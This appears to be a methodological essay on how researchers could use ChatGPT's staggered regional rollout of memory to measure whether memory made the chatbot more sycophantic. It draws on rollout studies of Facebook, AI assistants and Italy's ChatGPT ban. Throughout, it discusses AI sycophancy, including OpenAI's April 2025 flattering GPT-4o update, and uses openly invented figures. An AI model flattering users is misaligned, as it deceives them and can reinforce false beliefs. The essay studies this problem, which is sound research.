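In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it had seen memory contribute to "exacerbating the effects of sycophancy" in some cases, but had no evidence that memory broadly increased it. It did not describe the cases or say whether they involved saved memories or chat-history reference. The lack of evidence for a broader effect means little, because OpenAI said it had not tested specifically for sycophancy before launch. It had run A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new model, but these mainly indicated that people liked the model.

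### When a shared shock does not cancel out

As far as we can tell from OpenAI's accounts, the update reached both regions. Subtracting one region's change from the other's removes the update's effect only if the update increased ChatGPT's sycophancy by the same amount for people with and without chat-history reference. These invented figures give the share of users who receive a sycophantic reply on a given day.

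| Model | Europe, without the feature | Elsewhere, with the feature | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 4.4% | 0.4 |
| Sycophantic, if memory does not change the update's effect | 10.0% | 10.4% | 0.4 |
| Sycophantic, if memory amplifies the update's effect | 10.0% | 12.4% | 2.4 |

Suppose the two regions were identical before the launch. If memory does not change the update's effect, the difference is 0.4 points every day, and so is the estimate. If memory amplifies it, and the sycophantic model was in use for 4 of the 28 days, then:

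estimate = (24 × 0.4 + 4 × 2.4) ÷ 28 ≈ 0.7 percentage points

Half of this estimate comes from four days. It is a correct average for those weeks, but too high for an ordinary model and far too low for a sycophantic one. A regulator would probably care more about the 2.4, because OpenAI may release another faulty update and most users now have memory.

Memory could also have less effect when the model is sycophantic, because a model that already flatters nearly everyone can't flatter many more people. The estimate would then fall below 0.4.

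The update may also have changed how memory worked. Both regions had saved memories, so the change to when GPT-4o saves them applied to both. But if the new model also relied more on information about a user, that change would have had a larger effect outside Europe, where the model could also use past chats.

#### Separating the two effects with daily data

Researchers with daily data could divide the four weeks by the model in use.

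| Dates in 2025 | What ChatGPT ran on | What the difference between regions would estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10–23 April | GPT-4o before the update | Memory's effect with an ordinary model |
| 24–25 April | A mixture, as the update rolled out | Nothing clear: leave out |
| 26–27 April | The sycophantic version | Memory's effect with a sycophantic model |
| 28–29 April | A mixture, with a new system prompt | Nothing clear: leave out |
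| 30 April–7 May | The previous version again | Whether anything persisted |

Only two days isolate the sycophantic model, a Saturday and a Sunday, when people may talk to ChatGPT about more personal things. Researchers should compare them with the weekends of 12–13 April and 3–4 May, skipping Easter weekend. The estimate for the sycophantic model would also be imprecise. If days vary independently, a two-day average has about 2.6 times the standard error of a fourteen-day average.

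OpenAI may have better data than a single weekend provides. If its A/B test of the new model ran after 10 April and assigned users at random, OpenAI could compare the model's effect on test users who had chat-history reference with its effect on Europeans who did not. OpenAI has not said when the test took place.

The days after the rollback are the closest thing in the history of ChatGPT's memory to a direct test of whether memory keeps sycophancy going after its original cause has ended. The sycophantic model was gone, but people's conversations with it were still in their histories. ChatGPT could draw on those conversations outside Europe, while in Europe it could use only what it had saved from them as memories. The model had returned to normal for everyone, so memory would be the most likely explanation if the difference between the regions was larger from 30 April to 7 May than from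 10 to 23 April, and if it grew mainly among people who had used ChatGPT on 26 or 27 April.

### Other launches on the same dates

OpenAI made other changes to ChatGPT during the four weeks. It released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on 16 April and retired GPT-4 on 30 April. On 1 May it withdrew Monday, an irreverent personality it had offered for a month. If these changes reached both regions, they probably don't explain a difference between the groups. Researchers can check this by analysing only replies from GPT-4o.

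Another feature that OpenAI withheld from Europe would be a bigger problem. OpenAI lists none in its release notes for 10 April to 7 May, but this is only mildly reassuring because the notes also omit the April launch of chat-history reference.

Researchers who study the difference in default settings after 9 May have to account for other features that reached the two groups at different times. In May and June 2025, OpenAI gave subscribers outside Europe connections to Dropbox, SharePoint and other services while Europeans waited. These are mainly work tools. If they shifted people outside Europe towards work, where ChatGPT has fewer opportunities to flatter them, the study would underestimate memory's harm. One check is to repeat the analysis on people who rarely used ChatGPT for work before the launch.

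#### The new default model of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, Plus and Pro users got a memory upgrade, and GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as the default model for everyone. A study of subscribers alone would underestimate the memory upgrade's harm if the new model was less sycophantic than the old one, and overestimate it if the new model was more sycophantic.

Free users got the new model without the memory upgrade, so subtracting their change in sycophancy from subscribers' change removes the model's effect if the model affected both groups equally. It may not have, because part of the memory upgrade was in the model. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 Instant makes better use of past chats, files and Gmail for Plus and Pro users on the web. Researchers could estimate the effect of that part by checking whether sycophancy changed more in subscribers' web chats than in their phone chats, then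 subtracting the same comparison for Free users to remove any general difference between web and phone.

#### Model updates and advertising in June 2026

The period suitable for studying version 3 of dreaming, which American subscribers got on 4 June 2026, is shorter than the dates of memory launches suggest, because OpenAI also updated the model. It changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May, so only the last week before the launch had the same model as the weeks after it. On 24 June it updated the model again so that it would adapt more when users "push back on an answer". This could mean that the model responds better to objections or that it gives in more easily, so the update could directly affect a measure of sycophancy. Memory might also amplify the update's effect, so a cautious study would end on 23 June.

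Advertising complicates using Free users as a comparison. OpenAI began rolling out ads to Free and Go users in the United Kingdom on 4 June, the same day. If the ads made British Free users confide less in ChatGPT, and they received less flattery as a result, sycophancy among American Free users would appear to rise relative to Britain. Subtracting this rise would make version 3 look less harmful than it was. Canada is a safer comparison because its ads began seven weeks earlier, though they may still have been spreading in June.

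### Users who change groups or leave

Some people subscribed to get memory. A Czech user in the forum thread *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* wanted to move from the free version to Plus for the feature, but it was not available in the Czech Republic. A Canadian who wanted it could subscribe and get it. After 10 April, the Plus group outside Europe therefore gained people who particularly wanted memory.

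People who upgraded after 9 April make memory look more harmful if they attract more flattery anyway. Suppose sycophancy recurs for 4% of 1,000 existing subscribers and 10% of 50 new ones. The share among all subscribers rises from 4% to 4.3% (45 out of 1,050), although nobody's experience has changed. Keeping everyone in the group they belonged to on 9 April fixes this. People who upgraded later then count as Free users who have the feature, which shrinks the triple difference slightly, by about 2% if 2% of Free users upgraded.

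If OpenAI went by internet address, some Europeans could have gotten the feature early by using a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. The study would wrongly count them as still waiting and underestimate the effect. If 5% of the European group had the feature this way, a true effect of 0.5 points would appear as 0.475. OpenAI could look up which accounts had it. Outside researchers could ask volunteers whether they had it, or leave out anyone whose billing country differed from the country they usually appeared to connect from before the launch.

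#### Using a rival's memory

Europeans who wanted memory could also have turned to another chatbot. Google's Gemini had been able to recall past chats since mid-February, according to The Decoder, though the feature may not have been available to every European. Using Gemini could bias the study in either direction. If Gemini strengthened a false belief that users then brought back to ChatGPT, sycophancy would rise in Europe and the study would underestimate the effect of ChatGPT's memory. If users moved their personal conversations to Gemini, ChatGPT would have fewer occasions to flatter them and the study would overestimate the effect. Researchers can ask volunteers which chatbots they used and for what.

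#### Leaving and returning

Memory may keep people using ChatGPT who would otherwise have left. Counting people who leave as having no recurrence includes this retention in memory's effect, which is reasonable because ChatGPT can only flatter people who stay. But this method doesn't show whether memory makes ChatGPT more sycophantic towards people who would have stayed anyway.

Small differences in who returns make a difference between the groups very hard to explain. Suppose 80 of every 100 users return outside Europe and 76 return in Europe, because memory brought back the 4 extra users. Sycophancy recurs for 5.2% of the 80, or about 4 people. If these are the same 4 people memory brought back, the rate among everyone else is 0.2%. If none of them are, it is 5.5%. Both cases are extremes, but the range between them is much larger than an effect of half a percentage point. Researchers should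 therefore publish the share of users who returned in each region.

The bias could also run the other way. The users who got the worst flattery because of memory may have been the most annoyed by it and stopped using ChatGPT, which would make the group with memory look healthier than it should. Comparing how often users in each region left after a sycophantic chat would help reveal this.

### Language, holidays and news

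The April update may have affected some languages more than others. If it increased flattery most in English, sycophancy would have risen more outside Europe, and researchers would mistakenly attribute the difference to memory. Several languages are spoken both inside and outside the European group, so researchers can compare Ireland with Australia in English, France with Quebec in French, Spain with Mexico in Spanish, and Portugal with Brazil in Portuguese. If all four pairs give similar estimates, language is unlikely to be the explanation.

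Holidays would probably bias the estimate downwards, because Europeans had more days off and may have had more personal conversations as a result. The first of May is a public holiday in much of Europe but not in the United States or Canada. It is also a holiday in Brazil, where subscribers had the feature, so comparing Europe with Brazil removes that difference.

News events can bias the estimate in either direction. On 28 April 2025, the day OpenAI began the rollback, a power cut hit Spain and Portugal and Canadians voted in a federal election. Both events would have changed what people asked ChatGPT, and the power cut would have stopped some people from using it. Researchers can repeat the analysis leaving out one country at a time. If the estimate changes substantially when Spain or Canada is left out, local events may be responsible.

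### Placebo tests

A placebo test looks for an effect where memory cannot have caused one. If it finds one, something else is making the groups diverge.

One check repeats the comparison with a false launch date. The most useful date for the 2025 study is 27 March, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o but neither region had chat-history reference. If the difference between the regions changed after that date, GPT-4o updates probably affect the regions unequally, which would make the April update a greater concern. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year to May 2025, so researchers may have several such dates to test.

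Another version uses subscribers who had already opted out of memory and so did not receive the feature in either region. ChatGPT's sycophancy toward them should therefore have changed by the same amount inside and outside Europe. Because they are on the same plans as the people under study, this comparison would reveal the effect of any other feature that OpenAI gave only to paying users outside Europe, which a comparison of Free users would not. However, they are probably more wary of ChatGPT than most people and may react less to such a feature.

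Researchers can also use a placebo outcome, which memory should not affect but other causes would. Sycophancy in temporary chats is a good candidate, because these chats did not read memory in 2025 but did use the faulty model. If sycophancy in these chats rose more outside Europe than in Europe, the update probably affected the regions unequally. Spelling mistakes in users' messages would be a poor choice, because neither memory nor a sycophantic update should affect them, so the test would pass even if the update had biased the comparison.

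As with the weekly estimates in an event study, some placebo tests will fail by chance, so researchers should choose a few in advance and report all of them.

### Why a flat trend before the launch is weak reassurance

A test of earlier trends can miss a real difference in trends between the groups. Roth's *Pre-test with Caution* examines how serious this problem is in published work. He found 70 papers with event-study plots in three leading economics journals, 12 of which were suitable for his analysis. None of the 12 discussed how large a difference in trends its data could rule out.

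Roth then calculated what would happen if each study had a steady drift between its groups that the usual test would detect only half the time. In the worst case, the bias was larger than the effect the study reported, and a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

Passing the test can make the bias worse. Suppose memory has no effect, but the gap between the regions grows by 0.1 points a week. The true gap is 0.3 and then 0.4 points in the two weeks before the launch, and 0.5 points in the week after it. If researchers happen to measure the 0.4 as 0.3, the gap looks flat before the launch and the study passes. The gap then seems to jump by 0.2 points at the launch, twice the true drift. Studies that pass are more likely to contain this kind of error because it hides the drift. Among datasets that passed, Roth found a larger bias in the average effect for 10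 of the 12 studies. The bias in the effect for the first period after treatment could more than double.

His calculations assume a steady drift and cover only published papers, which may have been selected because their pre-treatment trends looked flat. They still suggest that finding no significant difference before the launch is not enough to rule out that the groups were already drifting apart.

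More data from before the launch make slow drifts between the groups easier to detect. According to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, a longer period gives a difference in trends more time to emerge. A study of the 2025 launch could look back about seven months. But Roth points out that extra history helps little if the threat to the comparison comes from events close to the launch. For example, researchers couldn't tell from seven months of similar trends before April how the regions would respond to a sycophantic model.

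Roth recommends considering methods that do not depend on passing a test. One is to adjust the estimate using a variable that the confounding event affects but the treatment does not, which here could be sycophancy in temporary chats. Another is to report a range of possible effects instead of a single figure.

### How much divergence would overturn the result?

Such a range depends on how far the trends could have diverged. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, base that limit on how far they diverged before the launch. Let *δ* be the amount by which the gap between the regions would have changed at the launch without the feature. Then:

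estimate = effect of memory + *δ*

Parallel trends means that *δ* is zero. Researchers can instead choose a number *M* and assume that *δ* is at most *M* times the largest change in the gap between two consecutive periods before the launch. They then calculate the range of effects that remain possible.

Suppose the estimated effect is again 0.5 percentage points. In the seven months before the launch, the gap between the regions changed by −0.1, +0.2, 0, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.1 points from one four-week period to the next. The largest change in either direction was 0.2 points.

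| *M* | Largest divergence allowed | Possible effect of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1.0 |

The conclusion that memory increased sycophancy holds unless the regions diverged, for reasons other than memory, at least two and a half times as much as in any earlier period. A real analysis would give wider ranges because both the estimate and the earlier changes contain sampling error.

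Deciding which values of *M* are believable is difficult. A value of 1 means April was no more unusual than the worst previous month, which is hard to defend for a month with a sycophantic update. If the outcome is measured daily, researchers could leave out 24–29 April and defend a low value for the other days. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) also lets researchers give some earlier periods more weight than others. For ChatGPT, periods in which OpenAI updated GPT-4o are probably the best guide to how the regions respond to a new model.

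A different limit suits gaps that drift steadily in one direction. If the gap had widened by 0.1 points in every earlier period, researchers could assume it would have widened by another 0.1 anyway, which lowers the estimate from 0.5 to 0.4. Allowing the drift to speed up or slow down by 0.1 gives a range of 0.3 to 0.5. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews and Wikipedia, used the limit based on the largest earlier change because its gaps mostly fluctuated around zero.

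The range could be narrower for the European launch in May, which subscribers were expecting. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* finds that the range can narrow when researchers assume some anticipation instead of attributing every change before the launch to different trends.

Under these bounds, a sudden jump in an event study is more convincing than a gradual rise to the same size. Suppose the gap never changed by more than 0.1 points from one week to the next before the launch. With *M* at 1, the groups could diverge by up to 0.1 points in the first week after launch and, because divergence can accumulate, by up to 0.4 by the fourth. A drift at twice the largest earlier weekly change would fully explain an effect that grows by 0.2 points a week. A jump of 0.8 points in the first week would require a change eight times as large as that earlier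 maximum. The April update could produce a jump, but not in the first week, because OpenAI began releasing it two weeks after it announced chat-history reference.

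## What have rollout studies of other technologies found?

Nobody appears to have published a study that uses the rollout of a chatbot's memory to estimate its effects on users. The nearest work is experimental. *MemUse* (2026) describes a chatbot that switched at random between memory conditions over four months, with users averaging 46.8 sessions each. The design compares each user with themselves, which removes differences between people, but it is better at showing how memory changes a single session than how it changes a user over time. If a session with memory strengthened a false belief, the user would bring that belief to later sessions without memory, and the difference between the two kinds of session would understate the harm.

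Facebook opened to American colleges in stages from February 2004, and students could join only with an email address from a college that had access. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the launch dates with a long-running student survey. They found that Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which they calculated is equivalent to the depression rate rising from 25% to 27%.

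*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied an AI assistant that suggested replies to customer-support staff as they chatted with customers. Using data on 5,172 staff, some of whom never got the assistant, the study found that it raised problems solved per hour by 15%.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) examines the removal of a technology instead of its rollout. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and access returned about four weeks later. The paper compares programmers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain, using the public records of over 36,000 GitHub users. The ban had no significant effect on overall output, but less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days without ChatGPT.

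The closest match to the European wait for memory is a rollout on the petition site Change.org, which gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool in October 2023, eleven weeks before Australians got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) found that the tool made the typical petition 49% longer but no more likely to attract support.

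| Rollout | Launch dates | How long the groups differed | Outcome | Could people get round the restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook at US colleges | Hundreds, but only four usable groups | Up to two full semesters after the launch semester | Survey answers | Hardly |
| Customer-support assistant | A separate date for each worker | Throughout the study, for those who never got it | Company records | Hardly |
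| Italy's ChatGPT ban | One | About four weeks, of which the study used four days | Public activity on GitHub | Yes, with a VPN or another AI tool |
| Change.org writing tool | One | 11 weeks | Text of petitions, comments and signatures | Yes, with other AI tools |
| ChatGPT's chat-history reference | One main gap between regions | About four weeks | Sycophantic replies in private chats | Partly, with a VPN, pasted chats or another chatbot |

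The customer-support study is the most convincing of the four because people doing the same job got the assistant in different months, and many never got it. The regional rollouts of ChatGPT's memory are more like the Italian ban and the Change.org launch, in which a whole country gained or lost access at once.

### Why some people got access first

Two employees of the company that made the customer-support assistant ran all the training, and they could hold only a few sessions a week. Managers tended to send members of the same team to different sessions to limit disruption for customers. The average share of a team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021, so for several months workers with the assistant had teammates who didn't have it yet.

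Managers still chose whom to send, and they seem to have favoured stronger workers. Workers who later got the assistant had been solving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. With the assistant they solved 2.5, so simply comparing the two groups would suggest that it added 0.8. The estimate falls to 0.3 when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare workers with their own earlier performance and allow for growing experience, so more than half of the apparent benefit had other causes.

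The researchers also repeated the analysis using the date when the first member of a worker's team got the assistant, because a manager's opinion of that worker should affect this date less. The estimate rose to 0.55, so favouritism probably didn't inflate the main result. A small randomized pilot gave similar results, but the researchers had no data on its control group, so they compared the pilot's users with all other workers who lacked the assistant.

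Facebook's launch order was much less random. The site started at Harvard, spread to other elite universities and reached many community colleges last. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, argues that the result depends on comparing these very different groups of students. Before Facebook existed, students in the first group of colleges had worse mental health than those in the last, and the gap was about as large as the estimated effect. Groups that differ this much at the start may have changed differently even without Facebook. When the first group is excluded, the estimate falls from 0.085 to 0.059 and is no longer statistically significant.

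Braghieri and colleagues replied that dropping the first group could make the estimate too low. Facebook seemed to do more harm to students at higher risk of mental illness and to those who had used it for longer, and the first group had more of both. Eckles accepts that this matters for the size of the average effect, but he thinks a higher-risk group is also a reason to worry more about parallel trends. His objection weakens the finding but doesn't refute it, because the difference between 0.059 and 0.085 is too small to detect with these data.

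Canadian and French ChatGPT subscribers probably have more in common than students at Harvard and at a community college, but the warning about starting levels still applies. In the invented figures used earlier, the regions differed by 0.4 points before the launch and the estimated effect was 0.5, roughly the ratio that troubles Eckles. Researchers who find such a gap in real data should be cautious about an effect of similar size.

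OpenAI's gradual release of chat-history reference outside Europe in April 2025 is the nearest equivalent to the customer-support rollout. Subscribers with the same plan in the same country got it on different days. If the order was arbitrary, OpenAI could compare these subscribers with one another without including Europe, but only until the release was complete.

### When a whole country changes at once

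Braghieri and colleagues collected Facebook's launch dates for 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, which listed the newest colleges. The dates from these pages should be accurate to within about two days. But to protect colleges' privacy, the organisation that ran the student survey revealed only the semester of each launch, which reduced hundreds of dates to four groups. For most of their analysis, the researchers left out answers from the launch semester because they couldn't tell whether those students already had Facebook. A similar rule could ruin a study of chatbot memory. If OpenAI released only monthly totals, April 2025 would mix nine days before the launch with three weeks after it.

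The Italian study covers only one event in one country. Kreitmeir and Raschky calculate their margins of error as if users were independent, which ignores anything that affected all Italian programmers that week. To check for coincidence, they reran the analysis as if the ban had begun a week earlier, and then as if it had happened before Easter 2022. Neither test produced a similar pattern, which is reassuring, but two other weeks are too few to show how often Italian programmers diverge from their neighbours by chance. Removing Austria, France or Spain from the comparison one at a time also made little difference, but every version uses the same Italian week.

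*Beyond Code* (2025) studies the same episode but also covers the end of the ban. It compares programmers in Italy with those in France and Portugal before, during and after the four weeks. If the Italians diverged from the others when they lost ChatGPT and converged again when it returned, coincidence would be a less likely explanation, because it would have to account for both changes.

The point when the later group gains access can serve the same purpose. Corpus and colleagues observed that petitions in the four countries moved in parallel again once Australians had the writing tool. A study of memory could look for the same pattern in Europe after 9 May 2025, but the result would be hard to interpret. Chat-history reference was off by default there, so the gap between the regions might remain even if memory had caused it.

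Corpus and colleagues also had Change.org confirm the launch dates. The company had tested the tool on some users for the 26 weeks before launch, and the researchers excluded that period because they did not know which users were in the test. The equivalent in a study of memory would be to drop the days when chat-history reference was still spreading outside Europe. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI finished that rollout, so they don't know how many days to drop, and each dropped day shortens a wait of only four weeks.

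### Effects that need time

The harm from Facebook grew over the semesters after it arrived at a college. The standard regression did not show this growth, probably because of its forbidden comparisons. The newer estimators did, but only for two semesters after the launch semester, because after that every college in the data had access.

To estimate longer-term effects, Braghieri and colleagues compared students at the same college in the same survey. In early 2006, for example, a first-year student at Harvard had been exposed to Facebook for one semester and a final-year student for more than three. Five semesters of exposure raised the likelihood of a depression diagnosis by about 32% and of being in therapy for depression by about 50%. This comparison assumes that the usual differences between younger and older students stay the same, but not that elite and community colleges follow the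 same trend. It works only because students arrive at college in different years.

ChatGPT users also join in different years, but time since joining is a poor measure of exposure to memory because new users have no old chats and may use the chatbot differently from people who joined in 2022. The Facebook results still suggest that a study limited to the four-week European wait could miss most of a harm that builds up slowly.

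Other effects appear quickly. The customer-support assistant raised productivity in its first month, and the gain grew slightly in the second month and then held steady. Four weeks would have been enough to detect most of that benefit. If memory causes sycophancy simply by putting old beliefs into the context, its effect may appear just as quickly.

Holidays can also make a short window shorter. The Italian ban lasted about as long as the European wait for memory, but to avoid Good Friday on 7 April, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared only four working days after the ban with the same days of the previous week. The effect on inexperienced programmers peaked two days after the ban and then faded. Four days of data are too few to tell whether it would have returned.

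### Measuring the right thing

The student survey in the Facebook study used the same questions from 2000 to 2008, so it recorded students' mental health before anyone knew Facebook would matter. The researchers combined all the questions about recent mental health into one index, which left them little room to pick the answers that gave the most striking result. They also gave more than 500 other students both these questions and a standard depression questionnaire, and the two scores correlated fairly well (0.66).

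The survey was limited by its average response rate of 37% and its reliance on self-reported symptoms. After Facebook arrived, students did not skip fewer of the sensitive questions or report more of other stigmatized experiences, such as sexual assault. This is evidence against the possibility that Facebook made students more willing to admit to depression instead of making them more depressed.

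A classifier that labels ChatGPT's replies could have a similar problem, because personal details might make a reply look more flattering than it is. Researchers could follow Braghieri and colleagues by checking what else would change if the measurement were wrong. For example, a classifier misled by personal details should also flag more replies as flattering when they mention the user's dog while correcting their arithmetic.

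The Italian case shows how much a study's conclusions can depend on the choice of outcome. In the first version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky emphasized a fall in software releases during the first two working days of the ban, followed by a quick recovery. In the 2024 version, which replaced it, they emphasized a rise in output among less experienced programmers. The first finding suggests that losing ChatGPT hurt programmers, while the second suggests that it helped some of them. Both could be true, because they concern different outcomes and groups of users.

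Corpus and colleagues reduced this risk by publishing their main analysis plan in advance and stating where they went beyond it. A study of memory needs such a plan even more, because researchers could count sycophancy per chat, per user or per day, and could choose from many kinds of conversation to measure it in.

The Change.org results also show that a change in text quality does not necessarily change outcomes. Independent raters judged petitions written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive, but the share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points. That fall could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3, but there is no sign of a large benefit.

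Memory could likewise make ChatGPT more flattering without strengthening anyone's false beliefs. Chat logs can show whether flattery increased, but they give only indirect evidence about beliefs. To measure beliefs properly, researchers would need a survey like the one given to students, asking ChatGPT users in both regions the same questions before and after the launch.

### Getting round the restriction

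Students could join Facebook only with an email address from a college that had access, and few similar sites existed. Nearly everyone joined once their college had access, and by September 2005 the first 100 colleges had 86 users for every 100 undergraduates. The survey didn't ask whether students had an account, but because so many joined, the effect of Facebook's arrival should be close to the effect of using it. Students who never joined might also have been affected through their friends.

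Memory is simpler in that respect because one subscriber's memory does not change another subscriber's chats. Researchers can therefore compare individuals without waiting for a whole community to get the feature. But Europeans who wanted memory had more alternatives than students who wanted Facebook. In *MEM-STRESS*, a participant whose chatbot lacked memory wished that it had "longitudinal memory" and could find patterns of stress in past conversations.

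Google searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, jumped in Italy within days of the ban. GitHub's coding assistant also remained available. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore argue that their estimates are a lower bound on the effect of losing ChatGPT. That holds if workarounds only diluted the effect, but experienced programmers may also have been better at evading the ban, which could explain why their output hardly changed. The researchers doubt this because experienced programmers did close fewer reported problems during the ban.

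Australians could use ChatGPT to write petitions while they waited for Change.org's built-in AI tool. Corpus and colleagues found similar levels of outside AI use in Australia and the other countries before the launch. They estimate that AI wrote over half of the petitions once people had the built-in tool. The study therefore measures the effect of adding a convenient tool to the ones people already have. An estimate based on Europe's delayed access to memory would similarly measure what the feature adds to existing workarounds, since Europeans could write custom instructions or paste in old conversations while they waited.

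Neither Corpus and colleagues nor Braghieri and colleagues could see directly who used the technology. The online retailer Alibaba had better data on use when it gave its customer-service staff an AI assistant. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), staff could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it, which let the researchers distinguish having access to the assistant from using it. In January 2026, ChatGPT began showing which past chats it had drawn on. If OpenAI keeps those records, researchers could make the same distinction for memory, but probably not for spring 2025.

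### What happens when the technology fails

Technical faults sometimes took the customer-support assistant offline. During these outages, workers who had been using it still solved problems faster than before they got it, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely, so they had apparently learned from it.

An unexpected fault in ChatGPT's memory would work like a brief withdrawal of the feature that users did not choose and could not prepare for. If ChatGPT remained more sycophantic toward affected users than toward users without memory, even with no notes or old chats in the context, memory may have changed the users themselves, as the assistant seems to have changed the workers. The test would need a fault that disabled only memory, and a record from OpenAI of when it began and ended and which accounts it affected.
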